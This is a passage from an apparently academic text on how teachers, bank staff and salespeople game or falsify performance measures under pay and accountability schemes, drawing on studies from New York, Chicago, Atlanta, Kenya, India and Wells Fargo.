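New York's high-school pupils take the Regents examinations in five core subjects, and the results decide whether they graduate. During the 2000s, a score of 65 counted towards the standard diploma, and older cohorts could earn a lesser diploma with a 55. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers and had a chart for converting raw marks to the final scale of 0 to 100.

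In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) examined 1.6 million of these exams, taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out scores near the two pass marks, and compared it with the actual numbers. Fewer exams than the curve predicted fell just below 55 and 65, and more fell at or just above them. They estimated that graders had pushed about 6 per cent of all core exams over a pass mark, and 44 per cent of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

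The extra scores fell in different places in different subjects because the marking rules differed. In maths and science, graders could usually add single points for partly correct answers, so almost all of the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. In English, one more point on an essay typically added four to the final score, turning a 63 into a 67, for example, so the excess was spread over the scores from 65 to 68. State tests for younger children in the same city, which the state marked centrally, had no such bunching.

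Correcting mistakes is a poor explanation for how often graders stopped at the exact mark needed to pass. The rules did require a second marking of maths and science papers that scored from 60 to 64, but graders who were only correcting errors would have lowered some marks and raised others well past 65.

Dee and colleagues tested in several ways whether pressure on New York's schools had led graders to raise borderline papers to a passing score. Each time, they estimated the share of borderline papers that graders had raised.

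| Group of exams or schools | Share of borderline papers pushed over |
| --- | --- |
| Exams in 2001–2002, before the new accountability systems | 60.0% |
| Exams in 2008–2010, after them | 42.4% |
| Schools that had missed the federal targets | 44.1% |
| Schools that had met them | 43.8% |
| Schools graded D or F by the city | 43.4% |
| Schools graded A or B | 42.1% |
| Schools offered a staff bonus | 41.3% |
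| Comparison schools without the offer | 44.2% |

The last two rows come from a randomised experiment. From 2007–2008 to 2009–2010, the city offered some schools up to $3,000 for each union-represented member of staff if the school met a target based partly on Regents pass rates. If graders had been trying to win the bonus, they should have raised more papers to the pass mark in those schools, but they raised slightly fewer. The three-point difference does not prove that bonuses make graders more honest, because the standard errors come from fitting the curve and do not allow for chance differences between the two groups of schools. The experiment is also a weak test of what a large personal bonus would do, because the target depended on attendance, course credits and graduation as well, so one borderline paper could hardly have decided whether a school met it.

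Dee and colleagues conclude that graders were mostly sparing their pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. They reach this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations, since they had no direct evidence of graders' motives and did not know who had marked each paper. Some of their results support it. Within a school, graders were less likely to help a borderline pupil with a record of bad behaviour or many absences and, to a lesser extent, one who had done well in earlier tests, which suggests that they used what they knew of the pupil. They also helped pupils in optional subjects such as chemistry and physics, which nobody needed for a basic diploma.

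Groups of colleagues seem to have had their own customs for marking borderline papers. The share that teachers pushed over the pass mark was about 24 per cent at the 10th-percentile school and 56 per cent at the 90th. Subject departments with high rates in 2004–2006 tended to have high rates in 2007–2009 if the same teachers were still there, but the link almost vanished where all of them had left.

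The practice declined when the marking rules changed. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the odd pattern of scores in February 2011, the state banned second markings. In the schools that later took part in a trial of central marking, the share of borderline papers pushed over the pass mark fell from 73 per cent in June 2010 to 17 per cent in June 2011. In June 2012, when teachers from other schools marked these schools' papers at central sites, the share was indistinguishable from zero, while it stayed at about 12 per cent in the schools still marking their own.

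Graders who raised scores out of kindness did not help every pupil. Dee and colleagues estimate that pushing a pupil over the pass mark raised the chance of graduating by 17 percentage points, but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 10 points. A pupil who fails algebra has to study it again before going further, and may then be better prepared for the next course.

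An outsider could have used the pass mark in this case to work out almost exactly where to look for altered scores. Relying on the pay formula would have led them to the wrong schools, because the markers apparently cared about something the formula did not include.

### How a test samples a subject

No exam can cover a whole subject. Suppose a year of maths contains 200 skills and the exam has 40 questions, each on one skill. If the examiners choose the skills at random, a pupil who has mastered 100 of the 200 should get about half the questions right, so the score is a fair estimate of what the pupil knows.

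Now suppose that 20 of the 40 questions test the same 20 skills every year. A teacher who has seen past papers drills those skills until the pupil has mastered them. The pupil already knew ten of them, so the drilling raises the number of skills the pupil knows from 100 to 110 out of 200, or 55 per cent of the subject. The pupil then gets all 20 predictable questions right and about half of the others, scoring 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. The score has risen by 25 points, while knowledge of the subject has risen by five. The other 20 points are score inflation, a rise in scores beyond the rise in what pupils know.

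Coaching pupils in the format of an exam can raise their scores without teaching them any more of the subject. A pupil who knows the answers to 20 of 40 four-option multiple-choice questions and leaves the rest blank scores 50 per cent. If the teacher persuades the pupil to guess the rest, the expected score rises to 62.5 per cent.

A self-interested teacher would do both, and would do more of it if the exam changed little from year to year. The pay formula gives her the motive, but predicting which skills she will drill requires looking at past exams.

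Researchers can check score gains by giving pupils a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared them for. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard did this in a large city school district that had replaced its standardised test. Scores fell sharply when the district introduced the new test, then recovered over the following years. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test, which teachers no longer had reason to prepare them for, and these pupils did much worse than earlier pupils had. The recovery on the new test had come largely from familiarity with it.

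Kentucky rewarded teachers for their schools' results. According to Glewwe and colleagues, Koretz (2002), in *Limitations in the Use of Achievement Tests as Measures of Educators' Productivity*, found gains of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that decided the rewards and much smaller gains on a test that did not. A gain of half a standard deviation would take a pupil from the middle of the range to above 69 per cent of pupils, but most of the gain did not carry over to the other test.

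A gap between two tests can reflect more than score inflation. The second test may leave out things that the state wanted taught, and pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. But lack of effort should lower the second test's scores every year, so it cannot by itself explain why they rose more slowly. Jacob found a similar pattern in Chicago, where teachers had no bonus at stake. Scores on the test that counted went up, with the largest gains in the skills it used, but younger pupils did no better on a separate, low-stakes state test.

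### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Glewwe and colleagues studied a programme that a Dutch charity ran in 100 schools in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. Half the schools, chosen at random, could win prizes for their teachers of grades 4 to 8. The top prize was a suit worth about $51, and the others were tableware, tea sets and bed linen. The prizes were worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary. Of the 50 eligible schools, 24 won, some for high scores and some for improvement, and every eligible teacher in a winning school received a prize.

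The charity judged each school by its average score in the district's annual exams. To stop teachers from getting rid of weak pupils, it counted everyone enrolled at the start. A pupil who missed an exam received 15 out of 100, or zero in English, which included an essay. Pupils who sat the exams averaged 38, and a pupil who guessed every answer would probably get about 25.

This rule makes getting more pupils to sit the exam far more rewarding than any other action. If a pupil who would have stayed at home sits a multiple-choice paper and gets the average score of 38, the school's total rises by 23 marks. To add as many marks by teaching a pupil who was going to sit the paper anyway, a teacher would have to raise that pupil's score by nearly two standard deviations. It must usually have been easier to persuade an enrolled pupil to turn up and the parents to pay the exam fee of about $2.

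By the second year, prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula. Their pupils were seven percentage points more likely to sit the district exams, and Glewwe and colleagues calculate that this accounted for about two thirds of the gain. The number of dropouts did not change. The extra candidates were already enrolled, and taking an exam taught them little.

The other third came from better scores among those who sat the exams. Their scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in the second year. The charity also gave pupils its own free exams, which did not affect the prizes, and the estimated gain on those was close to zero. The district exams were almost entirely multiple choice, while the charity's second-year exams mostly asked pupils to write in the answer. In the charity's English exam, pupils in prize schools did better than those in the other schools on the few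 harder multiple-choice questions. Their advantage on the written ones was smaller and not statistically significant. The largest gains on the district exams were in geography, history and religion, where memorising helps most.

Teachers were absent from school about 20 per cent of the time before the programme and just as often during it. Pupils reported no increase in homework, although 75 per cent of the teachers interviewed said they had assigned more. Classroom observers saw no change in how teachers taught. However, more schools offered extra exam practice sessions in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays.

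The evidence on learning is less certain than the evidence on exam attendance. The second-year gain on the district exams was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that it was not statistically distinguishable from the result on the charity's exams. Pupils may have learned somewhat more than the charity's exams could detect. The researchers did not find that the prizes harmed the rest of the children's education, but apparently the scheme did little to improve it beyond raising the measured results.

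The effect of the formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second. Before the first prize-giving, some teachers had not realised that absent pupils counted against them. People can game a formula in this way only if they have read it or at least seen its results.

### Bonuses in India

An experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh turned out better. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports on 300 rural government primary schools, chosen at random. In 100 of them, each teacher could earn a bonus for the progress of their own pupils. In another 100, teachers' bonuses depended on the progress of the whole school, and the last 100 had no bonus. In the first year, the formula paid 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average maths and language scores beyond the first five. A teacher whose pupils gained 12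 points would receive 3,500 rupees, a little under half of a typical month's salary. The average bonus was about 3 per cent of annual pay.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. If teachers had simply moved hours from unpaid subjects to paid ones, as in the multitask model, pupils would have fallen behind in science and social studies. Glewwe and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study, report that the bonus schools also did better on questions that tested understanding in an unfamiliar way. When maths and language results were pooled, pupils at every starting level gained at least 0.1 standard deviations, unlike the weakest pupils in Chicago.

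Muralidharan and Sundararaman had designed the formula and the tests with gaming in mind, and many of their choices correspond to a specific trick.

| Feature | Kenya | India |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | Prizes for about half the schools | Cash that rose with each point of average gain |
| Pupil who misses the final exam | Counts as a very low score | Counts as no gain in the first year, a loss of 5 points in the second |
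| Questions on the paid tests | Almost all multiple choice | Under half multiple choice, about 30 per cent on understanding |
| Markers | District exam system | Outside teams at a central site |
| Unpaid tests | No clear gain | Gains in science and social studies |
| Teachers' absence | No change | Not the main source of gains |

The bonus depended on the average gain, so a mark counted the same for every pupil and the bonus gave teachers no reason to ignore anyone. The penalty for absence was small, so a teacher gained little by persuading a pupil to sit the test unless the pupil had also learned something. Roughly the same share of pupils missed the tests in bonus schools as elsewhere. Few questions from one year's tests reappeared in the next. Teachers could still drill pupils in the textbook's standard exercises, which made up about 70 per cent of the questions, but they could not rely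 on those alone.

The formula had one threshold, a gain of 5 per cent in the first year, because the first test came just after the summer, when pupils forget things. Results showed no gap below the threshold, which might have appeared if teachers just short of it had strained for the extra point. As in Healy's model of executive pay, the bonus rose gradually from zero, so narrowly reaching the threshold earned almost nothing.

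Conditions in Indian schools probably contributed to the result, along with the design. Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out that about a quarter of Indian teachers were absent on a given day and fewer than half were teaching. Where so little teaching happens, almost any extra effort may do more good than harm, even if some of it is diverted towards tests. They also suggest that good teaching and exam preparation may not be very different in Indian schools, where lessons already revolve around exams.

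Teachers in the Indian bonus schools did not come to work much more often, but they seem to have taught more, and more effectively, when they were there. In Kenya, attendance did not improve either, and classroom observers saw no such change in teaching. Individual bonuses may partly explain the difference between the countries. After two years, they had raised Indian scores by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for shared bonuses, a difference significant at the 10 per cent level.

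Glewwe and colleagues are more cautious about the Indian results. Some questions in the subjects that earned no bonus were multiple choice, so pupils could have used exam technique there as well. Technique is a less likely explanation for gains on unfamiliar questions, although they do not rule it out. Since the two experiments differed in country, reward, test and formula, comparing them cannot show how much each contributed. Bonuses have sometimes achieved less than they did in Kenya. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two American experiments, in New York and Tennessee, where paying teachers for results had no effect on learning.

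### Paying for rank among similar pupils

The Indian formula removed the pass mark by paying for average gains. Barlevy and Neal (2012) proposed another way to remove it in *Pay for Percentile*. The school authority first matches each pupil with pupils in other schools who had the same past scores. At the end of the year, it works out what share of this group the pupil has outscored. The teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of those shares across her class. At $1 per percentage point, a pupil who outscored 60 per cent of the group would earn her $60, whatever the pupil's past scores.

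The pupils in the earlier table illustrate the effect on a teacher's incentives. Suppose each pupil's rivals have the same expected score as the pupil and the same standard deviation of 8 marks. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 8√2, or about 11.3. One extra mark therefore raises the pupil's chance of beating any given rival by about 0.4/11.3, or 3.5 percentage points. The increase is the same for the pupils at 40, 58 and 80 because each competes only against equals.

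A teacher paid by rank may still favour some pupils. If an hour of teaching adds two marks for a quick pupil and one for a slow pupil, she earns more by spending it on the quick one, as she would under a formula based on average gains. She can also still gain by coaching, because a teacher whose pupils have practised the exact test format will rank above teachers whose pupils have not. If every teacher coaches equally, the ranks and the total bonus stay the same, and the pupils have lost the time they spent practising.

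Barlevy and Neal propose to counter coaching by changing the test. Authorities reuse formats and questions partly so that they can compare this year's scores with last year's. If teachers' pay depends only on how pupils rank within one year, those comparisons are unnecessary, and examiners can write an unfamiliar paper each time. Teachers would then have much less to gain from old papers, but only if the authority changes the test as well as the pay scheme.

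Field trials of teacher bonuses have had mixed results. *Pay by Design* (Loyalka and colleagues, 2019) compared paying teachers in western China for rank, for average scores and for average gains. Paying for rank raised maths scores, and the other two schemes had no clear effect. *Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools* (Gilligan and colleagues, 2022) found no overall improvement in maths from a bonus in Uganda, but about 60 per cent of pupils were still attending two school years later, compared with 56 per cent in schools without the bonus. Ugandan schools often encourage weak pupils to leave before the final primary exam, because poor results bring unwelcome attention from the authorities. The bonus gave teachers a reason to keep those pupils.

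Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023), in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, compared two bonus schemes in Tanzania. One group of teachers earned money for their pupils' rank, and another for each skill threshold a pupil passed. Both schemes raised scores, and the thresholds worked at least as well. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the thresholds were set at several levels, so weak and strong pupils could each be close to one. Thresholds were also easier to understand. A teacher could see which skill a child still lacked and how much she would earn if the child mastered it, whereas a bonus for rank depended on the scores of children in other schools.

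## Falsifying the measure: altered tests and unauthorised accounts

Teachers in the Indian bonus experiment could not change their pupils' answers after the test, because outside teams marked the papers at a central site. Chicago's public schools were less careful in the 1990s. The test papers arrived a week or two before the test. Afterwards, school staff "cleaned" the answer sheets before sending them in, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which also gave them the chance to change wrong answers to right ones.

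Changing test answers is fraud, like putting a false date on a share option. It raises the performance measure without changing the underlying work. Whether people do it depends partly on factors outside the pay formula, such as who handles the records and who checks them.

### When falsifying pays

Let G be what an agent gains by falsifying the record, p the chance that she is caught, and L what she loses if she is caught. An agent who cares only about money falsifies the record when G is greater than pL.

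Suppose a teacher will earn a $2,000 bonus if her class reaches a target, and dismissal for cheating would cost her $100,000. If she cannot reach the target honestly, she gains on average by falsifying results when the chance of detection is below about 2 per cent. If she could reach it honestly with extra work that she would do for $500, falsifying would save her only $500, so the chance of detection would have to be below half a per cent.

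Suppose again that the target is out of reach, and that her principal dismisses one in five of the teachers who miss it. Reaching the target is then worth another $20,000 to her, and she can expect to gain from falsifying if the chance of detection is below about 22 per cent. The bonus is still $2,000, so the pay formula sets only part of G in this example, and it doesn't set p or L.

The comparison also suggests that falsification, unlike the other kinds of gaming, may most tempt people who have no hope of reaching a threshold honestly. Salespeople and Healy's executives tend to stop trying for a threshold once it is out of reach. A teacher who alters answer sheets, however, can correct as many answers as she likes, although a larger fraud is easier to notice.

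### Two signs of cheating in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched for altered tests in the records of Chicago's elementary schools from 1993 to 2000. They had every pupil's answer to every question in a multiple-choice test of reading and maths, for more than 40,000 classes. They could not look for erasures because they did not have the answer sheets themselves, so they relied on two other signs.

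One sign of cheating was a large gain that vanished the next year, because pupils keep some of what a good teacher taught them but learn nothing from answers that somebody else filled in. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 to 1, squared this year's rank, and added the square of one minus the next year's rank. A class at the 98th percentile whose pupils then drop to the 5th scores 0.98² + 0.95², or 1.86 out of a possible 2. If the same pupils make an average gain the next year, the score is only 1.21.

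The other sign was an unusual pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's background and other test scores to predict how the pupil would answer each question. They then looked for blocks of identical answers that were unlikely to arise by chance, and for answers that were too similar across the class, either overall or on a few questions. They also looked for pupils who missed easy questions and got hard ones right.

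An honest class can have strange answers or a large temporary gain in scores. Among most classes the two were only slightly related, but among the classes with the strangest answers, the share with a large temporary gain rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt used the slight relationship to estimate how many of these classes would have had large temporary gains without cheating, and attributed the excess to cheating. For example, if they expected 50 such classes and found 250, they would estimate that 200 had cheated.

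Jacob and Levitt used this method to estimate that between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent of classes cheated on at least one of the four parts of the test in a given year, depending on where they set the cutoffs. The estimate assumes that the two signs would have been only slightly related if nobody had cheated. They could not observe that directly, but they found no cheating when they applied the method to imaginary classes of randomly assigned pupils.

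The true figure is probably higher. When the researchers tested their method by altering real answers, it caught only 4 per cent of cases with three answers changed for a quarter of a class, and fewer than 60 per cent with six changed for half the class. It wrongly flagged a good teacher who had produced the same gain honestly only 2 per cent of the time. The researchers also left out a practice that seemed common, in which teachers filled in blank answers at the end of the test, often with the same letter for everyone. A teacher could claim to have taught pupils to guess that way.

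### Testing the same classes again

In spring 2002 the head of Chicago's schools invited Jacob and Levitt to try their method on new results. The district retested 117 classes a few weeks after the original test (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). Specially trained staff ran the retest and guarded the answer sheets. The researchers suspected cheating in 76 of the classes, and the rest were for comparison. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale in the table.

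| Type of class | Reading gain on the first test | Change on the reading retest | Maths gain on the first test | Change on the maths retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |

Classes that the researchers chose at random lost 2.3 points on average across the two subjects.

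Large gains are partly luck, so scores would have dropped somewhat on a second test even without cheating. The reading comparison is open to this objection, because the suspected classes with large gains had gained much more than the honest-looking ones. In maths, the two groups had made almost equal gains, but the suspected classes lost three times as much. Classes with suspicious answers and only ordinary gains also lost a lot, although luck had added little to their scores. Pupils knew that the retest did not count, but this should have lowered scores in every group.

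The retest also confirmed that the method misses some cheating. The district included four classes because of anonymous tips. The method would not have selected any of them, but their reading scores fell by 6.8 points.

### When the test began to count

Under Chicago's 1996 reform, a school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. If the school did not improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign its staff. The reform also made low-scoring pupils repeat a year.

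Cheating rose where these rules mattered most. In classes whose earlier results were one standard deviation below average, the two policies raised the chance of cheating on a given part of the test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 1.1 per cent. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. Teachers who cheated were most likely to do so for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, who were just below the norm that counted for probation. The pass-mark model predicts that teachers giving honest help would also favour pupils just below the threshold.

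The district did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during these years, so the threat of replacement alone was apparently enough to increase cheating.

The risk of punishment was also very low. Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 classes cheated each year, and they knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for it. That is roughly one punishment for every 2,000 cheating classes. At that rate, even a penalty of $100,000 has an expected cost of $50. A teacher who cared only about her own advantage had reason to cheat whenever a better score was worth more than $50 to her, yet the method found no excess of suspicious results in about 95 per cent of classes. Some teachers may have overestimated the risk, and others may have cheated too little for the method to detect. But many probably thought cheating was wrong, which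 the comparison of G with pL does not take into account.

### Atlanta's targets

In 2009 Georgia's standardised test counted towards the federal targets under No Child Left Behind, and Atlanta's school district also used it for its own, stricter targets. A state agency later had the answer sheets scanned for answers changed from wrong to right. It flagged any class where the number of these changes was more than three standard deviations above the state average. Some Atlanta classes were more than 20 standard deviations above it, and one was 53 above. Enough classes were flagged to cause the agency "severe concern" at 4 per cent of elementary and middle schools across Georgia and 51 per cent of those in Atlanta.

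The governor appointed three special investigators, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, who reported in June 2011. Their report, *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, describes more than 2,100 interviews. They found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators, including 38 principals. Eighty-two of the 178 confessed.

Some teachers corrected pupils' answer sheets after the test, in at least one case at a colleague's home, and some made plastic overlays to speed up the work. Others pointed to the right answer during the test, or stressed it when reading the choices aloud to young children. One pupil passed despite sitting under his desk and refusing to take the test. Some children's false scores were too high for them to qualify for the special help they needed.

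The 2010 test provided a further check, because by then newspapers had reported the erasures and the state had sent monitors to some schools. At Parks Middle School, which had had the highest share of flagged classes in Georgia, the share fell from 89.5 to 4 per cent. Several principals suggested that the publicity had made pupils afraid to erase, which may explain part of the fall. But the principal of Cook Elementary, where investigators had found organised cheating, had moved to another school. Flagged classes fell from 40.7 to 5 per cent at Cook, which now had monitors, and rose from 3.9 to 19.4 per cent at his new school, which had none. Pupils at both schools had heard the same news, so publicity does not fit this case, though it involves only one principal.

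### Bonuses, threats and supervisors

If an Atlanta school met 70 per cent of its targets, every employee received a bonus of between $50 and $2,000. The investigators thought this money gave people little incentive to cheat. They put most of the blame on the pressure to meet the targets and fear of the consequences of missing them.

The superintendent, Beverly Hall, told principals that she would replace them if they missed their targets within three years, and 90 per cent of principals changed during her time in office. Principals passed the threat on to teachers through bad evaluations and warnings of dismissal. One principal made a teacher with low scores crawl under a table at a staff meeting. At an annual celebration in a football stadium, staff from successful schools sat on the floor of the arena and the rest sat high in the stands.

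Teachers who confessed had reason to blame their superiors, so their accounts of their motives call for some caution. But many people told the investigators similar things, and cheating had also increased in Chicago without any bonus at stake. Fear of losing her job would have given an employee far more reason to cheat than a bonus of at most $2,000.

Supervisors also discouraged reports of cheating. A monitor at one school wrote on an official form that he had seen teachers pointing to answers. According to the investigators, his area's executive director gave him a blank form and told him to fill it in without that remark. She later reprimanded him over a similar report from another school. In terms of the comparison, managers had raised G, lowered p and added a penalty for honesty.

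The fraud grew because the district based each year's target on the previous year's results, including the false ones. Suppose 60 of a school's 100 fourth-graders can really pass and the target rises from 60 by three each year. If the teaching does not improve, the school needs three false passes in the first year, six in the second and 15 in the fifth. Anyone who read the target rules could have predicted this growth, at least for schools that had already started to cheat and were not improving. Salespeople and executives whose targets rise with past results have a reason to hold back, but employees threatened with dismissal this year have little room to do so.

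*The Atlanta Public Schools Cheating Scandal*, from the Georgia Public Policy Foundation, reports that 11 of the 12 educators on trial were convicted in April 2015, after six months, on charges that included racketeering. Hall, who was ill with cancer, died during the trial. Few teachers who altered a test in 2009 can have expected a racketeering charge, so the actual penalty is a poor guide to the one they thought they risked.

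### Accounts that customers never authorised

Bank employees can also create the records their employer uses to judge them. If a bank counts new accounts, an employee who opens one without asking the customer gets credit for a sale, though the bank may gain nothing from it.

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, agreed in 2016 to pay regulators $185m over its sales practices. These practices pushed thousands of workers to open as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers had not authorised, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The bank's independent directors then commissioned an inquiry, which led to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), based on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents.

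The inquiry blamed a high-pressure sales culture and Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of the retail division. According to *Best Banker in America Blamed for Wells Fargo Sales Scandal*, in Financial Advisor, the inquiry found that she had ignored how widespread the abuse was and accused her of obstructing the board's attempts to understand it. A high-pressure culture can include both the rewards for selling and the way managers treat those who sell too little, so blaming it does not show how many accounts employees opened to earn a bonus and how many out of fear for their jobs.

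The directors also had a stake in the inquiry's findings. The four who supervised it included the board's chairman and vice-chair, and shareholders were about to vote on whether to keep them. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls such reports only nominally independent. The directors had a reason to blame one division and executives who had already left. Their conclusions may still be right, but outside evidence would be more convincing.

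Wells Fargo punished far more people than Chicago had. *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* (Fox Business) reports that the bank dismissed 5,300 employees over five years in connection with its sales practices. If those employees had opened all 2.1 million accounts, they would have opened about 400 each on average, so the bank probably missed many other employees or many of the dismissed employees' earlier accounts. An employee may have faced a real risk of dismissal over a career and still have thought the risk from one more account very small. The board said it had not known of the 5,300 dismissals until the authorities announced the penalty.

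Wells Fargo penalised its senior executives later. In April 2017 it announced that it was taking back a further $28m from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, and $47m from Tolstedt, which brought the total cost to executives to more than $180m. Like the teachers in Atlanta, they probably found the eventual penalty hard to foresee.

### Who falsified, and how much

Falsification tended to occur where the rules attached to the measure rewarded it. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt found it in low-scoring classes and among pupils just below the norm. They also found that cheating was about 20 per cent more likely in a class when the share of pupils whose scores officially counted was ten percentage points higher.

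Other differences had more to do with opportunity. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes. Cheating was 65 per cent less common in classes that combined two grades, where the teacher would have needed two sets of answers. An outsider could have predicted both results only by knowing how schools ran the test.

Even that knowledge would not have identified most of the cheats. The best predictor of cheating was other cheating in the same classroom. A class with signs of cheating on the three other parts of the test was about 63 percentage points more likely to have cheated on the fourth than a class with no such signs. Cheating in the same classroom the year before raised the likelihood by about ten points. Many other classes with the same incentives showed no sign of cheating, so some of the difference probably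 lay in the teachers or their schools.

The amount of cheating is harder still to predict. The figures of 44 dishonest schools out of 56 in Atlanta and 5 per cent of classes in Chicago are not directly comparable. Investigators had chosen the 56 schools mainly because of their suspicious erasures, and counting schools instead of classes makes cheating look more common. If 5 per cent of classes cheated independently of one another, a school with 20 classes would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one that cheated. Better evidence that Atlanta was worse is that the state had flagged more than half of the classes in 21 of the schools, which a few teachers acting alone could hardly have caused.

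Atlanta also set more demanding targets than the federal ones that applied throughout Georgia, and it required larger gains from weaker schools, so the rules may explain part of the difference, though not who organised the cheating. Wilson and colleagues found that cheating at Parks Middle School began in 2006, the first year a new principal oversaw the test. The share of eighth-graders who met the maths standard rose from 24 to 86 per cent in a single year.

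The testing coordinator at Parks worked under the same targets but would not allow cheating, so the principal had to get him out of the building while teachers changed the answers. On one occasion, the principal took him to a retirement lunch. After the coordinator noticed that someone had disturbed his office, one teacher began to photograph the room before touching the tests so that he could put everything back.

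## Predicting behaviour when the pay formula changes

Most research on gaming tries to explain, after the fact, how people behaved under a pay formula. Often several explanations fit the record equally well. Suppose a sales force sells 100 units in an ordinary month and 130 in the last month of each quarter, when a bonus is at stake. The bonus may make salespeople work harder, or customers may like to buy at the end of a quarter. If the company abolishes the bonus, sales in the last month should fall to 100 under the first explanation and stay at 130 under the second.

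A researcher can adjust a model to fit past behaviour by allowing for customers' habits, leaving out an unusual group or changing the equations, but she can't fit it to behaviour that hasn't happened yet. Even a careful model such as Steenburgh's describes how people behave under one contract, not how they would behave under another. Heron and Lie came closer to a forecast when they worked out how the two-day reporting rule should affect share prices around option grants, but that rule changed how executives reported their pay, not the pay formula.

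A contact-lens maker, an Indian charity and a drug company each changed the formula itself while researchers were studying their staff.

### A contact-lens maker drops its quotas

Misra and Nair (2009), in *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, used three years of records on 87 salespeople at a large American maker of contact lenses to recommend changes to their pay, and the company made them. Daljord, Misra and Nair (2015), in *Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents*, describe the old plan. Each salesperson received a monthly salary and a quarterly commission on sales between a quota and a ceiling. The company could also change the next quarter's quota based on the salesperson's current results. Economists call this a ratchet, because good results now lead to a higher quota later.

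A ratchet can cancel most of a commission. Suppose a salesperson earns 10 per cent on sales above her quota, and each new quarterly quota is halfway between the old quota and the sales just achieved. If she sells an extra $1,000 above her quota, she earns $100. Her next quota is then $500 higher, which costs her $50 in commission, and the one after that is $250 higher, which costs her $25. If she always finishes between the quota and the ceiling, these losses eventually add up to $100, and her only gain is getting the money early. That gain is worth slightly less than $10 if she values a dollar next quarter at 95 cents today, and about $33 if she values it at 80 cents. Two salespeople with the same contract may therefore behave differently if one is more patient.

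Once a salesperson reaches the pay ceiling, an extra sale earns her nothing and still raises her next quota, so she does better to delay it until the next period. A salesperson with no chance of reaching her quota also gains by waiting, as under other quotas.

Each month, the salesperson in Misra and Nair's model knows her quota, her sales so far and how many months of the quarter remain. She chooses an effort e, and her sales depend on e and on luck. Her payoff for the month is E(W) − r·var(W) − de²/2, where W is her pay, r is her dislike of risk and d is her dislike of effort. She also counts the discounted value of later months, including the effect of current sales on her next quota.

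Nobody could observe a salesperson's effort. The company recorded visits to doctors' offices, but she could register with the receptionist, leave, and still get credit for a visit. Misra and Nair therefore inferred effort from sales, separately for each person. They first measured how monthly sales varied with the distance to the quota and the time left in the quarter. For example, if a salesperson's clients ordered $80,000 a month when she was past the ceiling and $100,000 when she was just short of the quota, Misra and Nair would attribute the extra $20,000 to effort. They then looked for the values of r and d that would make this pattern of effort the best one for her.

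The method works only if sales have no other reason to vary with the distance to the quota. The setting suited it because demand for lenses had little seasonal pattern, prices were fairly stable and salespeople did not set them, and each person had a separate territory. The researchers could still mistake luck for effort, since doctors who are prescribing a lot of lenses bring a salesperson closer to her quota and may keep ordering without any extra work from her. The model also represents only changes in how hard she works, so if she asked a doctor to order a week later, it would record the delay as a drop in effort.

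Because r and d describe the salesperson and not the plan, Misra and Nair could hold them fixed, put a different plan into the model and calculate what she would do. Their results favoured a plan without quotas. *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (Kishore, Rao and colleagues, 2013) summarises the advice as removing ceilings and calculating incentive pay over a shorter period. The company introduced a plan without quotas at the start of 2009.

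Misra and Nair report that behaviour and sales changed as the model had predicted. Revenue rose by 9 per cent, or about $0.98m a month. This figure compares sales before and after the change, and no group of salespeople stayed on the old plan for comparison. The company regularly launched new products, and a successful launch in 2009 would have raised revenue under any plan. In an article for Stanford's business school, Rigoglioso (2011) reports that the salespeople also liked the new plan, so they may have worked harder for a while out of goodwill. The recession probably reduced sales. Even if the plan caused the whole increase, nobody can say how much came from removing the quota and how much from removing the ceiling or the ratchet.

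The change in behaviour is better evidence for the model than the rise in revenue. A popular new lens would raise sales in every month, but it would not stop salespeople from speeding up and slowing down around a quota. The rise in revenue does suggest that some sales put off under the old plan never took place. If salespeople had only been moving orders from one quarter to the next, removing the quota would have changed the timing of sales but not the total. The company also changed its pay plan based on the model before anyone knew the result, so at least the direction of the change was forecast in advance.

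### Teachers at the end of the month

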